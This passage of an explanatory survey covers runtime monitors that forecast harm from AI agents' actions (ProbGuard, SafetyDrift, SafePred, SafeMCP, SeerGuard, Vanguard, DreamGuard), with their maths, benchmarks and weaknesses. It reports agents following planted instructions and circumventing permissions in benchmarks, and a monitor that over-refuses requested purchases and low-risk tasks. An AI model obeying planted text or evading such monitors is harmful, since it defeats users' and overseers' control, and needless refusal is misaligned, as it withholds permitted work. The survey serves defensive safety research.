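Substituting the second equation into the first gives $h_K = 0.18\,h_K + 0.12$. The 0.18 is the chance that the agent leaves the kitchen and comes back, where its chance of harm is again $h_K$. Solving gives $h_K = 0.12/0.82 \approx 0.15$ and $h_A = 0.4/0.82 \approx 0.49$. The chances of staying safe are therefore about 0.85 in the kitchen and 0.51 away from it.

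The same method works for larger chains. If the matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and the vector $r$ holds each unfinished state's chance of leading to harm in one step, then the vector $h = (I-Q)^{-1} r$ gives the chance of eventual harm from each of those states, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose the agent now leaves the kitchen and does not come back in time.

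| Step | State | Chance of harm | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the kitchen, stove on | 0.15 | Warning | | |
| 2 | Away, stove on | 0.49 | Warning | Warning | |
| 3 | Away too long | 1 | Warning | Warning | Warning |

A threshold of 0.9 produces a warning as soon as the stove is on, although 85% of such runs end safely. At 0.7, the warning comes when the agent has left but can still return. At 0.5, it comes only after the harm, because the agent's chance of staying safe while away is just above the threshold. This last result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the estimated chance of returning were 0.58 instead of 0.6, the chance of staying safe would drop to 0.49, and the warning would come at step 2.

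The horizon here is unlimited because the calculation covers every step until the run ends, but an engineer can limit it to a fixed number of steps. From the kitchen, the chance of harm is 0 within one step, 0.12 within two and 0.14 within four, so a monitor with a one-step horizon would detect no danger in lighting the stove.

### Thirty-eight seconds of warning

ProbGuard's developers tested it on Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. They took seven simulated scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations, and built the chains from 30 recorded runs of each. Because Apollo is not a language model, the test shows what the calculation can do with recorded behaviour in general, but not how well it predicts a language-model agent.

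Some traffic rules set deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when the car approaches a yellow light. A snapshot of the road does not show how long ago the light changed, so the developers added a countdown to the state. The countdown starts at 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each. If it runs out before the car stops, the chain enters a state that counts as a violation.

The developers advertise warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation. They also replayed safe runs from six other traffic situations and counted how many ProbGuard flagged:

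| Threshold | Warns when the chance of a violation exceeds | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning occurs at the threshold that flags every safe run, and a monitor that sounded an alarm at the start of every journey would warn even earlier. At 0.3, the only one of these thresholds without false alarms, average lead times range from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. The longest would give the braking car described earlier ample time, since it needed 2.7 seconds at 20 m/s. The shortest is a tenth of one control cycle, so in that scenario ProbGuard warned, on average, only as the violation happened.

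In a left turn designed as a stress test, ProbGuard estimated that a car creeping forward at less than 0.5 m/s had a 47% chance of collision with nobody else around and a 57% chance when another vehicle had priority. With a threshold of 0.5 for the probability of staying safe, ProbGuard would warn only in the second case. With the lowest threshold, 0.3, it would warn in neither, so it avoids false alarms at that setting partly by not warning even when a collision is more likely than not.

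The developers attribute the false alarms at higher thresholds mainly to how strict those thresholds are, and partly to errors in the learned chains. The choice of recordings may also have contributed. Chains built from scenarios that tend to produce violations will overstate the danger of ordinary driving if those scenarios share abstract states with ordinary driving. An operator would need to record normal journeys too, in roughly the proportion they occur.

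It is easier to set a threshold for a probability than for a measure of how far the car is from breaking a rule. REDriver, an earlier monitor, uses the second kind of measure, so it has to compare margins in metres with margins in kilometres per hour, and no single threshold suits both. With its threshold set to 0.4, it gave no advance warning in two of the scenarios.

### Halting a household agent, or reminding it

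The household test did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024), to carry out tasks in a simulated home. ProbGuard's developers again recorded 30 runs of each task to build a chain, then compared halting the agent with re-prompting it.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
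| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, halting prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it also prevented most of the useful work. A rough estimate from the table suggests that the forecasts only weakly distinguished runs that would end unsafely from runs that would succeed. Without a monitor, every run was either unsafe or successful, and halting can only cut a run short. Assuming the runs would otherwise have gone the same way, ProbGuard at 0.9 halted about 94% of those heading for an unsafe outcome and 82% of those heading for success. At 0.5, it halted about 47% and 31%, respectively.

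Re-prompting completed about as many tasks as halting at 0.3, with half as many unsafe outcomes. A mistaken alert does little harm when the agent can read it and carry on. However, the forecast may explain only part of the improvement. At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would have issued alerts in most runs, including most of the successful ones, so a fixed reminder of the safety rule in every prompt might have worked nearly as well. The table does not include a configuration with such a reminder.

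The first release also reported that AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules at each action and doesn't forecast, left 19.79% of outcomes unsafe. That is far worse than ProbGuard at its strictest setting but slightly better than ProbGuard halting at 0.5, so the unsafe rate alone does not show which method is better. These are also single results from ProbGuard's developers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims it examines across the field, partly because most of them rest on one study.

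### What 30 runs can establish

ProbGuard gives a "probably approximately correct" statistical guarantee. If the chain has enough data, its estimate of the chance of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. ProbGuard uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the error is at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

The mathematics comes from Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), who proved two such guarantees in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*. The weaker one concerns a single question, namely how likely a run is to end in failure, counted from its start. In the worst case, the number of runs it requires is

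$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{3.69}{0.02} \approx 185$$

With 30 runs, the same formula gives an error of up to 25 percentage points. If the forecast is 50%, the true risk could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, a range that includes all three thresholds used in the driving test. ProbGuard's developers estimate that their own chains need 185 to 1,016 runs. They acknowledge that 30 is too few and say they wanted to see whether the monitor would be useful with little data, not to certify it.

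Even with 185 runs, the theorem would cover only the forecast from the initial state. Bazille and colleagues show that, without smoothing, the chain's estimate for the start of a run exactly equals the share of recorded runs that failed. If 30 of 200 runs ended in a fire, the chain gives a 15% chance of fire at the outset, which can be calculated without a chain. The chain becomes useful in the middle of a run, when the monitor must estimate the risk from the agent's current state, such as just after it leaves the kitchen. ProbGuard applies the weaker guarantee to these forecasts, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

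The stronger guarantee covers all the states and every property an engineer can express in CTL, a standard logic. It needs far more data because small errors in the estimated chances of single moves can grow into large errors in the forecast. In an example adapted from Bazille and colleagues, a car almost always stays in the same abstract state from one control cycle to the next. In each cycle it has 10 chances in a million of moving to a crash and 10 in a million of moving to safety, so its chance of eventually crashing is 50%. If the estimates from the recordings are 5 and 15 in a million instead, the forecast drops to 25%, half the true risk.

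Driving chains behave much like this, and the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of cycles. ProbGuard reports how much each chain could magnify small errors: by a factor of 1 to 481 for the household chains and 10 million to 100 million for the driving chains. The amount of data needed grows with the square of this factor. The stronger guarantee would take 530 to about 100,000 runs per household task and is infeasible for driving.

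ProbGuard therefore went back to plain counts for the driving chains, which smoothing would have distorted badly. If a state has 10,000 recorded cycles and no exits, adding one imaginary observation of each exit gives each a probability of about 100 in a million, ten times the true figure in the example. But with plain counts, ProbGuard assigns zero probability to any route to a crash that isn't in the recordings.

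Other researchers try to make the chain itself cautious. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors that provably converge to an ideal monitor. In the paper's experiments, these monitors were more accurate and more cautious than alternatives, especially methods that learn to issue warnings without a model of the system.

### Five levels of risk for office work

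SafetyDrift, the forecaster that Dhodapkar and Pishori compared with language-model judges, uses a chain with a different kind of state, based on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert these measures into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A violation means that an agent with access to sensitive data or credentials has done something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email. The first two measures can only rise, so the state retains some information about the agent's earlier actions.

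Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chain from 285 runs of Claude Sonnet containing 2,375 moves. An agent at the mild level has a 0.74 probability of staying there, a 0.13 probability of rising to elevated and a 0.13 probability of going straight to a violation. SafetyDrift forecasts five steps ahead by raising the table of probabilities to the fifth power, whereas ProbGuard's forecast has no step limit.

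Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculated the chance of a violation over an unlimited number of steps, and found that every agent eventually commits one, whatever level it starts from. This happens because their chain has no state for a finished task. If the agent in the stove example could never finish cooking, it would keep leaving the lit stove, with a 40% chance each time of staying away too long, so it would be certain to cause harm eventually. The researchers note that real agents complete their tasks and stop, which is why they base their monitor on the five-step forecast.

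In the five-step forecasts, an agent has a 46.3% chance of a violation from the mild level but only 29.5% from the critical level. This is because mild states are common in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states are spread across all the tasks. When Dhodapkar and Pishori built a separate chain for each type of task, higher levels meant higher risk. For communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85.1% from mild and 96.9% from elevated. For data handling it was 56 to 67% from any level, and for system administration and debugging it was below 5%.

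SafetyDrift first warned 3.7 steps before the violation on average, usually at the mild level. This lead time is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because any warning in a communication run was bound to count as correct, and the lead time mostly measures how long the agent takes to get from reading internal material to sending a message. SafetyDrift also can't detect what a message contains, so an agent that removed all the personal details before emailing a summary would still count as having leaked them. Dhodapkar and Pishori warn that this may inflate the violation rate.

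A chain learned from one agent may not fit another. To check this, the researchers ran Claude Haiku 19 times on some of the same tasks. Its chance of going straight from mild to violated was 11.6%, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet on those tasks. This fits their suggestion that the task matters more than the model, but 19 runs are too few to establish it, and both models come from the same company.

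### When the present state leaves out something important

Every forecast in this section assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state. In the stove example, an agent that has gone to fetch a lid and one that has started cleaning the bathroom are in the same state, "away, stove on", and get the same 49% chance of harm. If the first almost always returns and the second rarely does, the forecast is wrong for both. More recordings would make the average more precise but would not fix this error. The ProbGuard paper states that its guarantee does not cover such errors.

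In SafetyDrift's real data, the state left out the type of task, and adding it reversed the order of the risks for the mild and critical levels. The countdown in ProbGuard's traffic rules solves a similar problem by adding the relevant history to the state. But each added true-or-false fact can double the number of states, and the probabilities for all of them must then be estimated from the same recordings.

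Interventions can also make the estimate wrong. ProbGuard builds its chain from runs without alerts and does not update it later. Once the agent receives an alert to return to the stove, it is more likely to do so than the chain predicts, so ProbGuard may keep warning about a risk that has already fallen.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. A chain that used only the current level predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.6% with the last two levels and 83.6% with the last three. A statistical test also rejected the assumption. They kept the simple chain because it needs less computation, and found that a monitor using the last two levels had exactly the same detection and false alarm rates. However, the type of task largely determines those rates, so comparing them is not a sensitive test.

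*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a more systematic check. Its method, TraceToChain, fits a chain to half of the recorded runs and applies two tests. The first compares a chain that uses one previous state with a chain that uses two:

$$\Delta = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains, which measure how well each fits the data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of probabilities estimated for each chain. The simple chain passes if $\Delta$ is positive, which means the longer memory does not improve the fit enough to justify its extra complexity. The second test compares how long the runs took to succeed with how long the chain predicts. If the chain fails either test, the engineer should split the recordings into more uniform groups before counting.

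SafetyDrift's overall chain would probably fail the first test. The longer memory improves its fit by 0.085 per move. If that average applies to all 2,375 moves, the first term is about −404, while the extra probabilities, of which there are at most 80, add at most 160. Separate chains for each type of task might do better.

TraceToChain has had little testing so far. On simulated data from seven agent frameworks, its chains predicted success rates within 5.3 percentage points of those in the other half of the runs, and all seven chains passed the second test. TraceToChain leaves testing on recordings from established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, to later work.

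A good fit to past runs does not help predict a harm that never occurred in them, such as the first Python upgrade that broke a package manager. If the engineer had listed that outcome as possible, smoothing could give it a small probability, but that probability would depend on how much data the engineer had collected rather than on how computers work.

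## How does a language model forecast the consequences of an agent's next action?

Language models have general knowledge of how computers behave, so they can forecast harms that don't appear in any recorded run, such as the damage from the Python upgrade. Two research groups used this knowledge to make web agents more successful. Gu, Zhang and colleagues introduced WebDreamer in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). It describes how a page would change after each candidate action, scores the descriptions by progress towards the user's goal, and carries out the best action. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues introduced WMA to prevent errors such as repeatedly buying a non-refundable flight ticket. WMA uses a model trained to describe only what an action changes, since most of a page stays the same. When the researchers showed GPT-4o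 the true outcomes of ten candidate actions, it picked the right action 73% of the time, compared with 53% without them. Later safety systems use the same kind of forecast to find actions that an agent should not take.

### From a proposed action to a risk score

SafePred, the monitor that Chen and colleagues released in February 2026, needs written safety rules. A language model extracts them from safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action should serve the user's task. Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with rules taken from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the rules fitted the tested harms more closely than an operator could expect in ordinary use.

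When the agent proposes an action $a_t$, the world model receives

$$x_t = (s_t, a_t, I, R, H_t, p_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is a text outline of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen, $I$ is the user's instruction, $R$ is the set of rules, $H_t$ holds the most recent steps, and $p_t$ is the agent's current plan. The world model is an ordinary language model with a long prompt. In a single response, it produces four things:

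1. A description of the next state, such as which dialog will open, what text will appear or which file the program will save.
2. A judgement of the long-term effect. The model considers whether the action advances the task, changes something irreversibly or creates an obstacle for later steps. It does not describe the screens in between.
3. A list of the rules that the action would break, with reasons. Malicious text on the screen does not count as a violation unless the agent acts on it.
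4. Guidance for the agent, if the action would break a rule.

SafePred converts the list of broken rules into a risk score and allows the action if the score does not exceed a threshold. If the agent has proposed several actions, it chooses among those that pass. If none passes, SafePred adds the guidance to the agent's prompt, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action. The cycle stops after a set number of attempts, but the published algorithm does not define what the agent does then.

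In one published example, an agent has to write a script and test it with administrator rights. It proposes to save the script and run it. The world model predicts that the computer will request a password and that the agent will type the literal word "password". The login will then probably fail, and over time the habit of writing passwords into commands could expose them in logs. The action breaks a rule against arbitrary decisions and gets a score of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. The guidance is to run the command and let the user enter the password. On its next attempt, the agent stops at the password prompt and waits.

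In the published examples, every action that breaks a rule scores 0.8, whether it breaks one rule or two, and every other action scores 0. The score is not a probability of harm. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would change nothing in these examples, whereas an operator can make ProbGuard gradually stricter.

SafePred also corrects mistakes that have little to do with safety. In another example, an agent keeps reopening the same bookmark dialog, and the guidance is to look in the browser's bookmark manager instead. In a third, an agent tries to repair a security flaw in a way that would corrupt the file, and the guidance includes the correct line of code. Agents completed more tasks with SafePred in Chen and colleagues' tests, but some of the gain may come from having a second model help with the task and not from foreseeing harm.

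Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 forecasts written by larger models. The researchers drew these forecasts from OS-Harm, one of the two benchmarks in the main tests, and evaluated SafePred-8B on the same benchmark. Its score there is therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast on unfamiliar tasks.

### Simulating the steps or judging the outcome

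A monitor could also look further ahead with a rollout, in which it predicts the next screen, then the agent's next action, then the screen after that, and so on. WebDreamer can do this, but Gu and colleagues found that simulating a single step worked best. They measured success at web tasks using models from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models or for detecting harm.

Chen and colleagues reject rollouts for two reasons. First, language models that serve as world models usually learn to predict one state ahead, and errors accumulate when they build on their own predictions. If each predicted step had a 90% chance of being right and no later step repaired an error, a five-step rollout would be entirely right 59% of the time and a ten-step rollout 35% of the time. Second, the environment can change, or an attacker can plant text, at any point in a run, and a simulation of limited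 length can't cover all such events. SafePred therefore judges an action's long-term effect directly from the current state and the rules.

The argument about accumulating errors is good, particularly for detailed screens. The argument about attackers applies equally to direct forecasts. At step 2, no monitor can predict the contents of a malicious email that will arrive at step 8, whether it simulates six steps or writes one sentence about the future. Forecasting again after each observation helps, and both designs can do that. Chen and colleagues tested SafePred without its short-term forecast and without its long-term one, but did not compare it with a version that uses rollouts.

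A direct forecast usually doesn't indicate when the harm will happen, so an operator can't calculate the expected lead time or decide whether the agent can safely take one more step to gather information. It is also hard to check, because a statement that an upgrade "may cause dependency problems" is compatible with almost anything that happens afterwards. If a rollout predicts that a service will be running at step 9, the operator can check at that step whether the prediction was wrong.

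A direct forecast can also miss harm that results from a combination of ordinary steps. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping test, each removal from the cart looked reasonable, and the problem became apparent only by working out which items would remain after several more removals. A model that reasons through those removals is doing a small rollout, even if its designers call the result a direct forecast. For the Python upgrade, a direct forecast is probably enough, because a model can recall the common warnings without simulating anything. Direct forecasts suit familiar kinds of accident, while rollouts could help with harms specific to one run if the world model is accurate enough.

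### Removing a tool before the agent can misuse it

SafePred evaluates an action after the agent has proposed it. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, ACL 2026) also intervenes one step earlier, by limiting which tools the agent can choose. Its monitor runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to software and data. When an agent requests the list of tools, SafeMCP leaves out the dangerous ones. This works with any agent that uses the server, but it can't restrict tools that the agent reaches by another route.

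Wang and colleagues sort states into three classes that resemble those of reachability analysis. In a safe state, no available action can cause a catastrophic failure. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one action could cause such a failure. An unsafe state is a failure or a state from which every action leads to one. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states, the ideal monitor would permit exactly the actions

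$$\Phi^*(s_t) = \{a : P(s_{t+1} \in \mathcal{U} \mid s_t, a) = 0\}$$

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that every state that isn't unsafe has at least one permitted action. The proof works only if each action has exactly one possible outcome. If every available action in a state had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the state would not count as unsafe under their definition, yet no action would have zero risk.

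In practice, a language model estimates these classes in words. When the agent calls a tool, SafeMCP predicts the tool's response, classifies the resulting state, and lists the tools that would be dangerous to use in that state. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise the call runs, and SafeMCP leaves out the dangerous tools the next time the agent requests the list of available tools.

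In one example, an agent is about to create an account for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. SafeMCP predicts that the response will contain the account's private key. It classes this state as critical and removes the email tool, because anyone who reads the key could take the money. The agent still creates the account. Removing the tool restricts the agent less than halting it would, but it also blocks harmless emails at that step.

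In another example, SafeMCP's first forecast is wrong. A user wants an agent to send a smart lock's access history to the property manager, Jason. SafeMCP predicts that a search for "Jason" will return two clearly distinct people, so it removes nothing. The real search returns several similar records with ambiguous addresses. When the agent then tries to email the history to one of those addresses, SafeMCP uses the real search results to predict a privacy breach and blocks the email.

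Wang and colleagues trained the monitor from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in three stages. They first trained it to predict tool responses and to list unsafe actions that come later in a run. They then trained it on 2,000 worked examples, divided equally among the three classes. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct classifications and gave partial credit for tool lists that were nearly right. With an all-or-nothing reward for the lists, the monitor stopped just as much harm on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, but the agent's score on harmless requests fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

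The table below shows results from two other benchmarks. ToolEmu contains 144 tasks with vague or incomplete instructions, so it mostly tests for honest mistakes. PowerSeeking Bench, which Wang and colleagues created, contains 112 tasks whose instructions encourage the agent to get around permissions. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Benchmark and agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with it | Usefulness without SafeMCP | Usefulness with it |
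|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ToolEmu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| PowerSeeking Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Usefulness rose on PowerSeeking Bench, partly because the benchmark gives credit for safe alternatives, such as reporting that a permission is missing. Usefulness fell on ToolEmu, and it fell more for the agent that was more useful to begin with.

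The gains in safety are large, but Wang and colleagues built their training runs with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm. On Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were new to SafeMCP, the average safety score still rose from 31.2% to 77.6%. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so agents current in late 2026 may start from a different level of safety.

When Wang and colleagues left out the first training stage, safety on ToolEmu with GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.80. Learning how tools respond therefore seems to help, but the same stage also taught the model to list later unsafe actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of predicting the next state.

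### The next screen of a phone

A phone agent acts by tapping, swiping and typing, and a single tap can make a payment or delete data. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first checks the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests. Before each action, the monitor uses the current screenshot and the proposed action to predict the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent cannot propose a different action.

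Yu and colleagues chose to forecast the next screen in words rather than images because its exact appearance rarely affects safety. The forecast must include the fact that a tap will allow the phone to install apps from unknown sources, but it can omit the colour of the switch. Generating text also takes less computation than generating an image, and the check takes about 1.7 seconds per action.

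Few recordings of dangerous phone use exist, so the 148,000 training examples come from several sources. About 59,000 are general safety questions unrelated to phones. Another 48,000 are yes-or-no questions about what the next screen will show. Some 33,000 pair a screenshot and an action with a predicted screen and a safety label, mostly written by a larger model. The remaining 8,000 are text-only descriptions of safe and unsafe actions in popular apps.

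Some of these labels are very strict. In one example, the user wants to buy a white T-shirt and the agent taps the checkout button. The label is "unsafe", on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised. A monitor trained on such examples may block purchases the user has requested.

Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They report combined scores that weight dangerous completions against needless refusals, and usefulness against caution. Solving those scores for their components gives these approximate shares of tasks:

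| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 49% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 69% | 65% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 49% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 79% | 69% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SeerGuard | 13% | 66% | 34% | 17% |

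SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the dangerous completions. It also reduced the share of low-risk tasks that GPT-5.1 completed from 92% to 65%, though Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal.

Most of the protection came from checking individual actions. With only the instruction check, the Qwen agent still completed about 38% of the high-risk tasks. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks begin with an instruction that looks harmless.

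Another test used Qwen3-VL-8B, the model the monitor was built from, without the monitor's training. The agent completed 14% of the high-risk tasks, almost the same as with the trained monitor, but refused about 29% of the low-risk tasks instead of 17%. The training therefore did more to reduce false alarms than to improve the detection of danger.

In a separate test, several models judged 204 complete recorded runs, half of them unsafe. MobileWorld, a model trained to predict phone screens but not to judge risk, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.594, compared with 0.667 for the untrained Qwen3-VL and 0.723 for SeerGuard's model. MobileWorld scored lower than Qwen3-VL even though it was slightly better at predicting screens.

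### Rewarding forecasts that improve the verdict

A forecast can be accurate about unimportant details but omit the one event that matters. The training method JANUS (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding a forecast partly for its accuracy and partly for leading to the right verdict. It produces a monitor called Vanguard.

The paper's example resembles the Python upgrade. An agent has set up lighting software that needs a specific version of a graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to install a newer driver to train a machine-learning model. The new driver would stop the lighting software from working. A monitor can predict this only if it connects the plan with the earlier setup.

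Because recordings of such accidents are scarce, Xiong and colleagues used language models to generate them. One group of models writes a task, a set of tools and a standard for judging the agent's behaviour. If the scenario involves an attack, another model selects where to plant the malicious text. A further model then acts as the agent while a simulator generates the tools' responses, so no real tool runs. A reviewing model rejects runs that are inconsistent or incomplete, or that lack the intended risk. The scenarios cover harmful users, malicious content in the environment, and an agent's own errors, such as a mistaken assumption or a missed dependency.

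Each run was then split at its important decisions into the steps so far and the steps that followed. For each split, GPT-5.5 labelled the first part as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarized how the run continued. This produced 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 were safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe. The labels and summaries all come from GPT-5.5 and describe invented events, so Vanguard may have learned GPT-5.5's mistakes as well.

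Vanguard starts from Qwen3-8B and learns two tasks. Given the first part of a run, it writes eight different summaries of what might happen next. For each summary, it then gives eight verdicts. A verdict earns 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the correct format. The reward for summary $k$ is

$$r_k = 0.5\,\mathrm{Sim}(S_k, s) + 0.5\,u_k$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}(S_k, s)$ measures how well the summary $S_k$ agrees with the summary $s$ of the real continuation, and $u_k$ is the average reward of the eight verdicts that used $S_k$.

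Suppose one summary has a similarity of 0.8 but leads to the right label in four of eight verdicts. If all the verdicts have the correct format, $u_k$ is 0.55 and the summary scores 0.675. Another summary has a similarity of 0.6 but leads to the right label in all eight verdicts, so it scores 0.8. Training raises the probability of summaries that score above their group's average, so here it favours the second summary, which is less complete but more useful.

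The reward needs to include both usefulness and similarity. A model rewarded for usefulness alone could learn to write summaries that hint at the right label, whether or not they describe a plausible future. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, the agent completed 39.2% of the harmless tasks when the reward was usefulness alone, 35.1% when it was similarity alone, and 68.0% when it combined the two, the same as with no monitor.

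During a run, Vanguard writes one summary before each action and then gives its verdict. The gate blocks the action only if the verdict is "unsafe", so "potentially unsafe" actions go ahead. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the agent and measured how often an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe:

| Benchmark | No monitor | Best other defence | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, planted instructions | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
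| Agent-SafetyBench, varied unsafe behaviour | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench, poor planning in long tasks | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

LPS-Bench is the most relevant of these benchmarks because many of its harms are delayed, and it also shows by far the largest improvement. However, AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which Xiong and colleagues report how many harmless tasks the agent completed. On the other three, a monitor that blocked every action would get a perfect score.

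They also tested how much the forecasts contribute, using averages over AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench:

| Version of the monitor | Attacks or unsafe runs | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Trained with forecasting, but gives verdicts without a summary | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Uses the real continuation as its summary | 5.2% | 68.0% |

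This is fairly strong evidence that forecasting improves the verdicts of a model of this size, since the base model is the same throughout and both safety and usefulness improve. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. The version without summaries is also at a disadvantage because it was trained to use them. The last row suggests that most of Vanguard's remaining failures would persist even with a perfect forecast.

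Forecasts from early in a run were much less useful. When Vanguard could read only the first quarter of each run, 28.0% of runs still ended in a successful attack or unsafe behaviour, compared with 17.5% when it could read the first half.

### One state ahead and a judgement about the rest

None of the four systems was tested against another, and their benchmarks, agents and measures differ. The results above therefore can't be used to rank them, but their designs are easier to compare.

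| System | What it predicts | How far ahead | What judges the forecast | What happens after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Changes on the screen and the effect on the task | One state, plus a general judgement of later effects | The same model, in the same response, using written rules | The agent gets guidance, revises its plan and tries again |
| SafeMCP | The response of a tool | One state, plus the tools that would be dangerous there | The same model, in the same response | Dangerous tools disappear from the list, and unsafe calls return an error |
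| SeerGuard | The next screen, in words | One state | The same model, in the same response | The task ends |
| Vanguard (JANUS) | A summary of the agent's later actions and their results | The rest of the run, with no fixed number of steps | The same model, in a second response | The gate blocks the action |

Three of the four predict a single state and assess anything beyond it only through a verbal judgement. In one of SeerGuard's examples, a note on the phone contains a planted instruction to buy 100 shares, and the agent is about to open a trading app. The next screen would show only the app's harmless opening page. SeerGuard refuses the action because a purchase might follow, although the predicted screen doesn't include one. Vanguard does describe later actions, but in one short paragraph rather than by predicting each state in turn. So, unlike a Markov chain calculation, none of the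 four can give a horizon in steps.

SafeMCP and Vanguard also forecast different things. SafeMCP forecasts what an agent could do with the available tools, much as reachability analysis covers every possible action. Vanguard predicts what the agent will probably do, which is closer to ProbGuard's use of past runs. If an agent can email a private key but seems unlikely to, SafeMCP may remove the email tool, which also hinders harmless work that needs email, while Vanguard may let the agent continue. Vanguard interferes less but depends on predicting the agent's behavior correctly.

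In all four systems, the same model makes the forecast and judges it, so a mistaken belief about the environment can distort both the forecast and the judgment. The next observation offers some protection. For example, SafeMCP blocked an email after the search for Jason returned unexpected results. In the Python upgrade, the next observation comes too late to help.

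## Can a small network forecast harm without describing the future?

A written forecast can leave out the detail that matters for safety, and a language model needs time to write it. Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard to avoid both problems. It summarises the run so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, predicts how the proposed action would change those numbers, and computes risk scores from the prediction.

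DreamGuard's own networks are small, but they depend on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to convert each piece of text into 2,560 numbers. Qwen3-4B doesn't generate any text, which saves most of the time a forecast would otherwise take.

### A state made of numbers

When the agent proposes an action $a_t$, DreamGuard does four calculations:

1. It combines the current observation with a running summary of the earlier steps, $h_t$, to estimate the present situation, $z_t$.
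2. It computes the summary that would follow the action, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$. The function $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, a network that learns which parts of a summary to keep and which to overwrite.
3. From $h_{t+1}$ it predicts the next situation, $\hat z_{t+1}$, before any new observation exists.
4. Two further networks use this predicted state, the action and the task instruction to compute two scores between 0 and 1. The immediate-hazard score $p^{\text{haz}}_t$ estimates whether the action itself would cause harm. The prefix-risk score $p^{\text{pre}}_t$ estimates whether the run is heading for harm.

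If the action runs, DreamGuard discards the predicted state and estimates the new one from the real observation. It therefore never bases one prediction on another, and any forecast beyond the next state comes from the prefix-risk score.

The summary serves the same purpose as the abstract state in a Markov chain, but no engineer has to choose the facts it contains. In principle, it could differ between an agent that left the stove to fetch a lid and one that left to clean the bathroom. However, nobody can say what any of its 1,024 numbers represents.

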